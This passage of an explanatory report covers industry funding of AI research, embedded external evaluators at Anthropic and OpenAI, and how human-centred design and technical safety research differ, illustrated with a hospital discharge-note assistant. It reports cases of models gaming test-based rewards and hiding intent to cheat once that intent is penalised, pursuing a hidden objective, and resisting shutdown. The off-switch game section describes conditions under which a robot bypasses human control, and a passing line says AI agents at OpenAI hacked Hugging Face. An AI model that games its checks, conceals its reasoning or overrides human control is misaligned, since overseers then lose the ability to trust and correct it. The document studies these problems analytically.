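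Stanford's general policy on affiliate programmes requires results funded by membership fees to be open to the public, so companies cannot buy exclusive findings. They may still influence which subjects get studied. A programme whose members include businesses such as Accenture is unlikely to have produced many projects on whether insurers should use AI at all.

HAI also rates some of its members. IBM joined one of HAI's affiliate programmes in 2024–25 and then received the highest score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. There is no sign of favouritism, and the Index team publishes its criteria and scores, so readers can check each one. Publishing them protects against bias better than a promise of independence does, but the Index would be easier to trust if it listed each company's payments to HAI beside its score.

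### What industry money does to research

Most of the good evidence on how funding affects research conclusions comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as the choice of what to compare a drug with.

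In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how sponsorship affects the topics of health research. They found that companies favoured questions about products they could sell. Influence over topics seems more relevant to AI institutes than influence over results, because their donors rarely have a stake in the outcome of a particular trial.

There is more evidence about how common company funding of AI research is than about its effects. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities, including Stanford. More than half of the AI specialists whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Joel Klinger and colleagues (2020) found that companies' own AI research covered a narrower range of subjects than universities' research. Neither study can show that a grant changed a researcher's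 topic or conclusions.

Companies choose whom to fund, so a difference in opinion between funded and unfunded researchers does not by itself show that the money influenced anyone. Suppose that 50 of a field's 100 researchers are critical of a company, and the company gives grants to 20 of the other 50. None of the funded researchers is critical, compared with 50 of the 80 unfunded ones (63%), even though the grants changed no one's opinion.

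The grants may still change the field. If each pays for two doctoral students who come to share their supervisor's outlook, the field grows to 140 people, of whom 50 are critical, and the critical share falls from 50% to 36%. A sponsor can therefore influence what a field studies even if a professor in that field truthfully says it never influenced her.

A stronger design looks for changes in funding that individual researchers did not cause. A 2023 study of American universities by Tania Babina and colleagues used sudden swings in federal funding for narrow fields. Where federal money fell, researchers published less, started fewer high-technology companies and took out more patents, and private funders replaced part of the money. This is reasonable evidence that the source of funding changes how open research is. The study doesn't cover AI ethics, but it suggests that the recent federal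 cuts could matter even to institutes that replace the lost money with corporate funding.

A direct test of whether company funding affects what AI researchers publish would compare the later publications of researchers who narrowly won a company's grant with those of researchers who narrowly lost. Companies and universities have the lists of applicants, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

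### Academic computing

Researchers who want to study large models need computing power as well as salaries. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Governments have responded by building shared computers for researchers.

Britain's version is the AI Research Resource. Its first stage cost £250 million and consisted of two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation, which called the speed of the set-up remarkable and found that 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. Most users thought access was worth the effort of applying, and about two fifths said it had led to new products, services or other innovations. These are users' own judgements, so they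 probably overstate the benefits somewhat.

Capacity was sufficient during the period the evaluators studied, but demand has begun to strain it, partly because the government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, now also gives start-ups time on the machines. The hardware also ages quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers in a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The government has promised to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030.

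Salmon also describes a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that Britain's demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion hours a year, measured on a standard Nvidia chip, to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure looks much too high. Supplying 33 billion hours a year would take nearly 3.8 million chips running day and night. According to the forecast, national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which would require more than half a million chips, but Isambard-AI has about 5,400. The predicted growth of roughly thirtyfold may be more reliable, although it comes from the same study.

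Mentions of AI in research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years. Scholars in these fields are less likely to have a laboratory with its own computers. National facilities supply just under a third of the computing that universities as a whole use, though the survey behind that figure probably over-represents existing users.

Shared computers don't give academics access to models whose owners keep the weights private, so a national computing resource solves only part of the access problem. New York's new centre will face the same limit.

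### Working inside the companies

Companies have let outsiders test unreleased models for some years, on strict terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Testers signed confidentiality agreements, which also covered the unreleased models' answers, and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offered to pay testers regardless of their results, and some declined.

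The terms of access loosened in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Anthropic has gone further so far. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

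The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. The access let METR estimate, in its first results, that those models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

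METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason but also a commercially convenient one. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

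METR's public disagreement with its host, Anthropic, is better evidence of its independence than the wording of an agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's assessors

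OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI sets the scope of each organisation's work. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of the relevant kind to date. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to consultancy than to auditing.

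Assessors themselves have published the fullest accounts of the terms they work under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves its staff. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report, including those results, goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management.

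Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish something its researchers hear in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that her team ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this rule and another that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

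| | Outside testers at OpenAI, 2025 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early models, some with fewer safeguards | Internal tools and data, interviews with staff | Selected models, training data and records, approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts |
| Length | Varied | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
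| Company's control over publication | Written approval required | Can redact, no veto | Can request redactions; must confirm what staff say | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What assessors can reveal about limits | No general right in the published excerpts | That redactions occurred, and whether they mattered | How redactions and refusals affect conclusions | Access requested and refused, and the effect of redactions |

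Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considered talking to employees important because they point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the promise but is still good to have, since nobody forced OpenAI to start one.

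Even with complete access, auditors would have difficulty assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors normally check a definite claim by a settled method. But AI companies seldom make claims about loss of control that an outsider could verify this way, Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), and researchers do not agree on how to measure the risk. The public then has to trust the assessors' judgement. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly stressed the need for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

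### Who is missing, and company institutes

None of the four organisations at OpenAI is a university institute, and their assignments concern whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. These questions are urgent, but a researcher with the same on-site access would not necessarily study which patients or workers lose out when a model behaves as intended. That would require data on who uses the models and for what, which is the information companies disclose least.

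Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under its co-founder Jack Clark. It combined three of the company's research teams, which worked on dangerous capabilities, societal effects and economics, and it employs economists and social scientists alongside engineers. Its staff can use information that an academic would have to request, and they can in principle raise a concern before a model is released. But they work for the company whose products they study, and the company can reorganise or close the institute more easily than a minister could redirect the Alan Turing Institute.

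An in-house institute can still be very useful to outside researchers if it releases data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that young people's employment had fallen most in occupations where AI automated tasks, and they relied on Anthropic's published figures to distinguish automation from assistance. Those figures described only how people used Claude, and the team could not collect equivalent data from other companies. If Anthropic stopped publishing them, the team would still have its payroll records but would lose its best means of telling whether AI was helping those workers or replacing them.

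## Human-centred design and technical safety research compared

An institute with money, computing power and access to a model still has to decide what to examine. Researchers in human-centred design mostly watch people use a system, while technical safety researchers mostly test the system itself. The difference would matter to a hospital that wants software to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what still needs attention. Each group would find faults in the software that the other would probably miss.

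### Shneiderman's two axes

For decades engineers treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale, so more automation meant less control for the user. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's widely cited 1978 list has ten levels, from the lowest, where the computer offers no help, to the highest, where it decides everything and ignores the human.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, drew automation and control as separate axes, so a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus. His most detailed example is a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients.

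| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock of 6 to 10 minutes prevents an overdose | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software adjusts the dose to the patient and the illness, prevents overdoses and explains the limits |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, which cannot tell how much pain the patient feels |

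In the design that is high on both axes, a control centre would also monitor hundreds of pumps and collect data to improve the next model.

Shneiderman does not want every product to be like this. An airbag has to act before anyone could decide, and someone learning the piano does not want it to play itself. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software depended on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, and the pilots had not been trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent, such as driving a train too fast round a curve.

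The framework is better for suggesting designs than for judging them, because neither axis has a unit. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control as future research. He also leaves open what happens when people lose the skills they need if the automation fails, and how they can stay alert when they rarely have to act. Both problems affect the discharge assistant. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, insists that humans keep the final decision, but a doctor who signs 40 drafts a week also needs the time and knowledge to use that authority well.

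### Value sensitive design

Shneiderman concentrates on the person who operates the system. Value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, also covers people who never touch it. A design team carries out three kinds of investigation and goes back and forth between them:

- **Conceptual:** the team works out whom the technology will affect and which of their values are at stake.
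- **Empirical:** it interviews and observes those people to learn what they care about and how they behave.
- **Technical:** it examines how particular features support or obstruct those values, and designs new ones.

For the discharge assistant, hospital doctors are the direct stakeholders. Patients, family doctors, pharmacists and relatives are indirect stakeholders, because they depend on the letter without using the software. The hospital doctor may want a short letter she can check quickly, while the family doctor may need to know why a colleague stopped a medicine. A team that interviewed only the software's users could easily miss this conflict.

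Value sensitive design does not specify whose values should take priority when people disagree. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made this criticism in 2011, arguing that the method needs an ethical theory to separate the values that deserve support from those that people merely happen to hold. Without such a theory, a team can interview everybody and still favour the paying client.

### What safety researchers look for

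Safety researchers worry about *misspecified objectives*. Developers can seldom write down everything they want, so they reward something easier to measure. The system may then find a way to score well without doing what they meant. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) calls this specification gaming or reward hacking. The hospital program that predicted spending had a misspecified objective but did not game it, since it forecast spending accurately.

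In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a clear case of a model gaming its reward. They trained the model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed the tests. It sometimes learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, and a second model could often detect this by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

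In a 2025 study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested the robustness of language models to false information. Doctors wrote 300 short cases, each containing one invented medical detail. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the instructions reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Real patient records also contain false details, because staff copy old notes and make typing errors.

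Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of interpretability in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. The successful teams also searched the training data, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of access in general than for interpretability alone.

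Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive Alignment* that models' refusal rate for harmful requests has risen from almost zero in early language models to more than 97%. They also observe that most evaluations look for failures. A discharge assistant could pass all of these evaluations and still write letters that family doctors find useless.

### How the two agendas differ

| | Human-centred design | Technical safety research |
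|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | People cannot do what they need to do, lose control or skill, or suffer from a system that others use | The system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, or breaks under unfamiliar or hostile conditions |
| Whom or what researchers study | Users and, in value sensitive design, others whom the system affects | Models, with people mainly as raters or as a simplified "human" in a mathematical model |
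| Methods | Interviews, observation, prototypes, trials with users | Training experiments, adversarial tests, inspection of internals, proofs |
| Proof of success | People do better with the system than without it in realistic work | The system passes tests it did not train on, or a theorem holds under stated assumptions |
| Usual remedies | Change the interface, the task or the division of work | Change the objective or the training, or add monitors and restrictions |

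Individual researchers often work in both fields, but published papers show the difference in emphasis. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences, usually recorded as which of two answers a rater chose, and researchers are increasingly replacing human raters with models. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback or training them to be helpful and harmless, so it mainly represents mainstream alignment research.

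The effects of AI on its users' minds receive even less attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 for their paper *Brainrot*. They found 10 on threats to cognitive and mental health, and none on deskilling, the loss of ability from letting a machine do the work. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and theirs did not cover the main conference on human-computer interaction. Other researchers study these effects, but the people who train models are unlikely to come across the results at their own conferences.

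### A hospital discharge assistant

Suppose a hospital installs a language model that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, which a doctor corrects and signs. Doctors spend up to half their working day on electronic records, according to *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, and badly written summaries have been linked to medication errors and readmissions.

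Current models write discharge summaries fairly well. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test in a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones a doctor had written. The AI's versions were about as correct as the doctors', more concise and somewhat less complete, and the total scores did not differ. But both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%, and they rejected 9 of the AI's summaries (3.1%). At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year could expect about 300 such summaries, and it would rely on the doctors who sign them to catch them.

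#### Over-reliance

User studies suggest that doctors often do not notice errors in AI drafts. In an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, primary-care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates adds that they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the problem, and a test of the model alone would have counted the errors but not how many reached patients.

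Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This is worrying for the discharge assistant because junior staff write most discharge summaries.

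General training in AI does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors with such training. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on health-care innovation, doctors who saw flawed advice on three of six cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower. Explanations are not a dependable remedy either, because they sometimes increase users' trust in wrong recommendations, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes.

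Human checking is still worthwhile. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a study in which it cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain, but a junior doctor who did not treat the patient for most of the stay has less to compare the draft with. Omissions are particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

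A designer could respond by changing who does what. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* suggests that the doctor write the note and the model review it. This would save less time, but the doctor would still get practice at working out what had happened to the patient, and the software would look for the omissions that people find hardest to see. Researchers can test smaller changes in randomised trials, as they do with drugs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for instance, reports such a trial, with 72 doctors, of a prompt meant to make them scrutinise advice according to how reliable it is.

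Teams may overlook over-reliance at the planning stage, since mistakes by users were among the less common risks in Stanford's ethics reviews.

#### Gaming the target

The hospital's supplier will want to improve the assistant, and a convenient measure is how often doctors sign a draft unchanged. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the problem with this measure.

For example, a patient's record might contain an unclear note about a blood thinner. If the draft letter mentions a change of dose, it is right 80% of the time. Doctors correct half of the wrong drafts, so 90% of these drafts overall go out unedited. If the draft leaves the change out, doctors notice only 5% of the time, so 95% go out unedited. Training on the share of drafts sent unedited therefore favours leaving the change out, although 90% of the letters would be correct if the draft mentioned it (80% from the start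 and 10% after correction), compared with 5% if it did not.

Nobody intended this result, and doctors who used the assistant might be pleased with it, because they would see shorter drafts and make fewer edits. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* treats a low rate of editing as a sign of quality. Physicians in the study changed 31.5% of AI-written text, compared with 44.8% of text by other physicians. That is reasonable evidence there, because the study asked them to revise towards a set standard. It would be much weaker evidence on a busy ward, and even weaker after the supplier had trained the model to reduce edits.

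A safety researcher could find the fault without any doctors. She would prepare test records in which she knew every important fact, count how many of those facts reached the draft, and compare versions of the model before and after the training. She would also check whether the missing facts were mostly the kind that doctors seldom verify. The lower completeness in the Dutch study shows that tests need to count omissions as well as false statements, though it is not evidence of gaming.

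This fault links the two agendas because training can reinforce any mistake that doctors regularly miss. Safety researchers can identify those mistakes through user studies.

#### Rules for the hospital

Some faults lie outside both the software and the doctor's use of it. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that staff can open a chatbot in a browser and use it for documentation without any decision by the hospital. Careful testing of the official assistant does not prevent this. The hospital needs a rule on which tools staff may use with patients' records, and probably an approved tool good enough that staff do not want another.

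Checking also takes time. In the simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a ward with 20 discharges a day would need 90 minutes a day for checking. If managers count only the time the assistant saves and reduce staff accordingly, doctors will check less, however good the interface is.

Someone also has to be accountable if a letter harms a patient, and the hospital has to decide who can suspend the assistant, who sees the error reports and whether high-risk medicines need a second check. Shneiderman covers some of this by calling for independent oversight and a management culture that encourages people to report failures. User studies and model tests can inform these decisions, but researchers have no authority to make them.

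### The off-switch game

Both agendas give people the power to stop a system, and safety researchers have studied when a system would have reason to let them. The best-known analysis is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which came out of work connected with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It addresses the problem that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards.

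In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain whether the action would. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct and never makes a mistake.

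- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a faultless human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. If the human switches it off, the robot can infer that the action would have been harmful.

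#### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 14*e*. This falls to 0, the value of switching off, when *e* is 6/14, or about 0.43. If the human chooses at random, *e* is 0.5 and waiting is worth −1.

When the human's error rate is above 0.43, the robot in this example switches itself off, since acting at once is still worth only −2. That is a fairly safe way to fail. An overconfident robot is more dangerous. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the action being good, it values acting at once at 8.5 and waiting at 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it will bypass any human who errs more than about 9.5% of the time. If the true probability is still 0.6, each such action leaves the human worse off by 2 on average.

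A machine is sometimes right to bypass human control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But an overconfident machine would treat competent adults the same way.

#### Estimating the error rate

Human-centred studies can measure how often people err, and they show that a single error rate is not enough. Let *a* be the share of good actions the human blocks and *b* the share of bad actions she allows. Waiting is then worth 6 − 6*a* − 8*b*. Wrongly allowing bad actions matters more here because a bad action does twice as much harm as a good one does good.

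The mammogram experiment gives rough values for both, if a wrong rating after a correct suggestion counts as blocking a good action and a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion counts as allowing a bad one.

| Readers | *a*: wrong after a correct suggestion | *b*: wrong after a wrong suggestion | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | −1.6 |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | −1.1 |
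| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | +0.6 |

With these error rates, waiting for approval is better than switching off only if the reader is very experienced, and even then only slightly. Halving the inexperienced readers' value of *b* would raise the value of waiting from −1.6 to +1.6, so a better interface or working method could make their oversight worthwhile.

The figures are an illustration and should not be read as a forecast for discharge letters. The radiologists chose among several ratings instead of approving or stopping an action. The researchers also won the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions before making 12 of the next 40 wrong, which is probably a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

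#### Making the system defer

The game shows when deferring would serve the robot's aim, but not how to train a real system with that aim and the right amount of uncertainty about it. Working that out is a difficult task for safety research.

More uncertainty makes the robot defer more, but it also makes the robot less useful, so designers cannot simply make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this assumption among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are reasonably sensible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to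 any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In the paper's example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely.

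| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks first only with new-system code. So even an assistant whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational user can have a reason to act without asking her.

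The discharge assistant is in a similar position, since it has read the whole record and the doctor has met the patient. Garber and colleagues show that full communication solves the problem, because whoever hears everything the other knows can make the decision alone. But partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange only a little, can lead the assistant to defer less. A hospital might reasonably accept a lower average result, 1 instead of 1.75 in this example, to keep the doctor in charge, because it cannot be sure that the assistant shares her aims.

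*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds such a preference into the system. It uses separate rewards for doing the task, deferring to people and keeping the off switch working, and ranks the task last. The paper proves that such a system would defer in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Developers would still have to train a model that pursued these rewards.

Tests of existing models give mixed evidence on whether they resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some did, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* interprets most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against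 widespread resistance. The paper accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations, but doubts that this supports predictions of catastrophe. Hospital staff can give a model clear instructions and explain the reason for a shutdown, so an experiment that included both would be more informative about hospital use.

### Whether alignment is human-centred computing

Some researchers see no reason to separate the two agendas, since both are meant to produce machines that do what people need. Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, argues in about a page that alignment is a type of human-centred computing, the academic field that includes human-computer interaction. He writes that researchers in that field have asked for over 40 years whom a technology should serve, how to find out what those people want and how stable their wishes are. He thinks alignment researchers risk reinventing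 this work under new names.

The hospital program that predicted spending supports his view, since its developers met their technical target but had chosen the wrong one. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes for a statistics blog, makes a similar point by comparing researchers in human-computer interaction with consulting statisticians. A client may want help with a technique, but statisticians are often most useful when they get the client to reconsider the goal. Hullman is less optimistic than Gilbert about the practical result. Machine-learning researchers can often design their own rating tasks and have little incentive to adopt slower methods, so she advises researchers in her field to learn enough machine learning to prove the field's value.

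"Alignment" covers aims that can conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: building a system that reliably does its tasks, one that does not worsen social problems, and one that does not pursue its own goals against human interests. Work that reduces false statements in a model's answers serves the first aim and often the second. Someone worried about the third may object to the same work if it comes without safeguards, because it makes a potentially hostile system more capable. A field that included all three aims would still have to choose between them when they conflict.

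A reader of Hullman's post made the objection more concrete. The reader could not see how a better interface would help if a powerful model had a goal incompatible with human goals and could manipulate people to achieve it. Hullman answered that her field covers far more than interfaces. That is true, but interviews with users would not reveal a goal that the model hides from them. Baker and colleagues caught their model cheating by reading its reasoning, but lost that evidence when they trained the model not to show it.

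Gilbert limits his claim to what he calls the sensible kind of alignment and sets aside the community most worried about hostile AI. He is largely right about the goal of that kind of alignment but less convincing about methods, because even an ordinary discharge assistant can game its target without its users noticing.

Laukkonen and colleagues, a group of alignment researchers that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose broadening alignment to include helping people and communities flourish. This would cover much of what human-centred designers study. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism and want users and communities to choose the goals. But a hospital, its doctors and its patients may choose different goals, a problem that value sensitive design also faces.

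### Alignment in both directions

Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that researchers too often treat alignment as a one-way process in which the machine adapts to fixed human values. They propose "bidirectional" alignment, which adds research on how people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. They argue mainly that people change as they use a technology, so a system that matched their wishes at the start may not match them later.

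The discharge assistant could change how its users judge letters within a few years. Doctors who trained before it arrived can compare a draft with the letter they would have written, but those who have only ever edited drafts may judge a letter by how closely it resembles the assistant's usual style. Their error rate would rise even if the software stayed the same, and a study from the first year would no longer apply to them. Research on deskilling is almost absent from the main AI conferences, so Shen and colleagues are right that developers are neglecting something important.

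But asking people to adapt can excuse a bad system. A supplier whose assistant omits medicines could offer a course on spotting omissions and call this alignment. The trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that such courses may protect patients less than the supplier would claim, although the doctors' training was general and did not include practice with one tool's typical mistakes.

Adaptation also makes success harder to measure. If family doctors get used to vague letters, they will complain less and may become more satisfied, although the letters are no better. A system that learns from their approval would then score well partly because it had lowered their expectations. A hospital can guard against this by keeping some measures that do not depend on opinion, such as the number of medication errors in the month after discharge. Researchers should study how people change, but they should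 not credit a system merely because people have learned to tolerate it.

### Work that people cannot judge

Human-centred methods depend heavily on people's ability to tell whether a system has helped them. Safety researchers expect that ability to fail as AI takes on harder work. They use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that would let people supervise systems whose output they cannot easily check. Doctors using the discharge assistant already face a mild form of this problem, since they can read a whole draft and still miss what it leaves out.

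*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder case, a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for four years and could not certify that all the calculations were correct, a problem that a better layout of the proof would not have solved.

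The best reply from designers is that people do not need to judge the whole output if they can judge something smaller. Terry and colleagues call this *evaluation support*. A programming assistant, for example, can run its code in an isolated environment so that the user sees whether it works. Similarly, Thomas Hales led a project, finished in 2014, that rewrote his Kepler proof in a form that software could check line by line. People then had to trust only the checking program and make sure that the proof established the right statement.

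Discharge letters have no such checker, because nobody has formally defined a complete letter. Design can still reduce the work of checking them. The assistant could link each sentence to the passage in the record that supports it, so the doctor compares a dozen sentences with their sources instead of rereading the record. Links cannot reveal omissions, so a separate program could list every medication change in the record and mark those missing from the draft.

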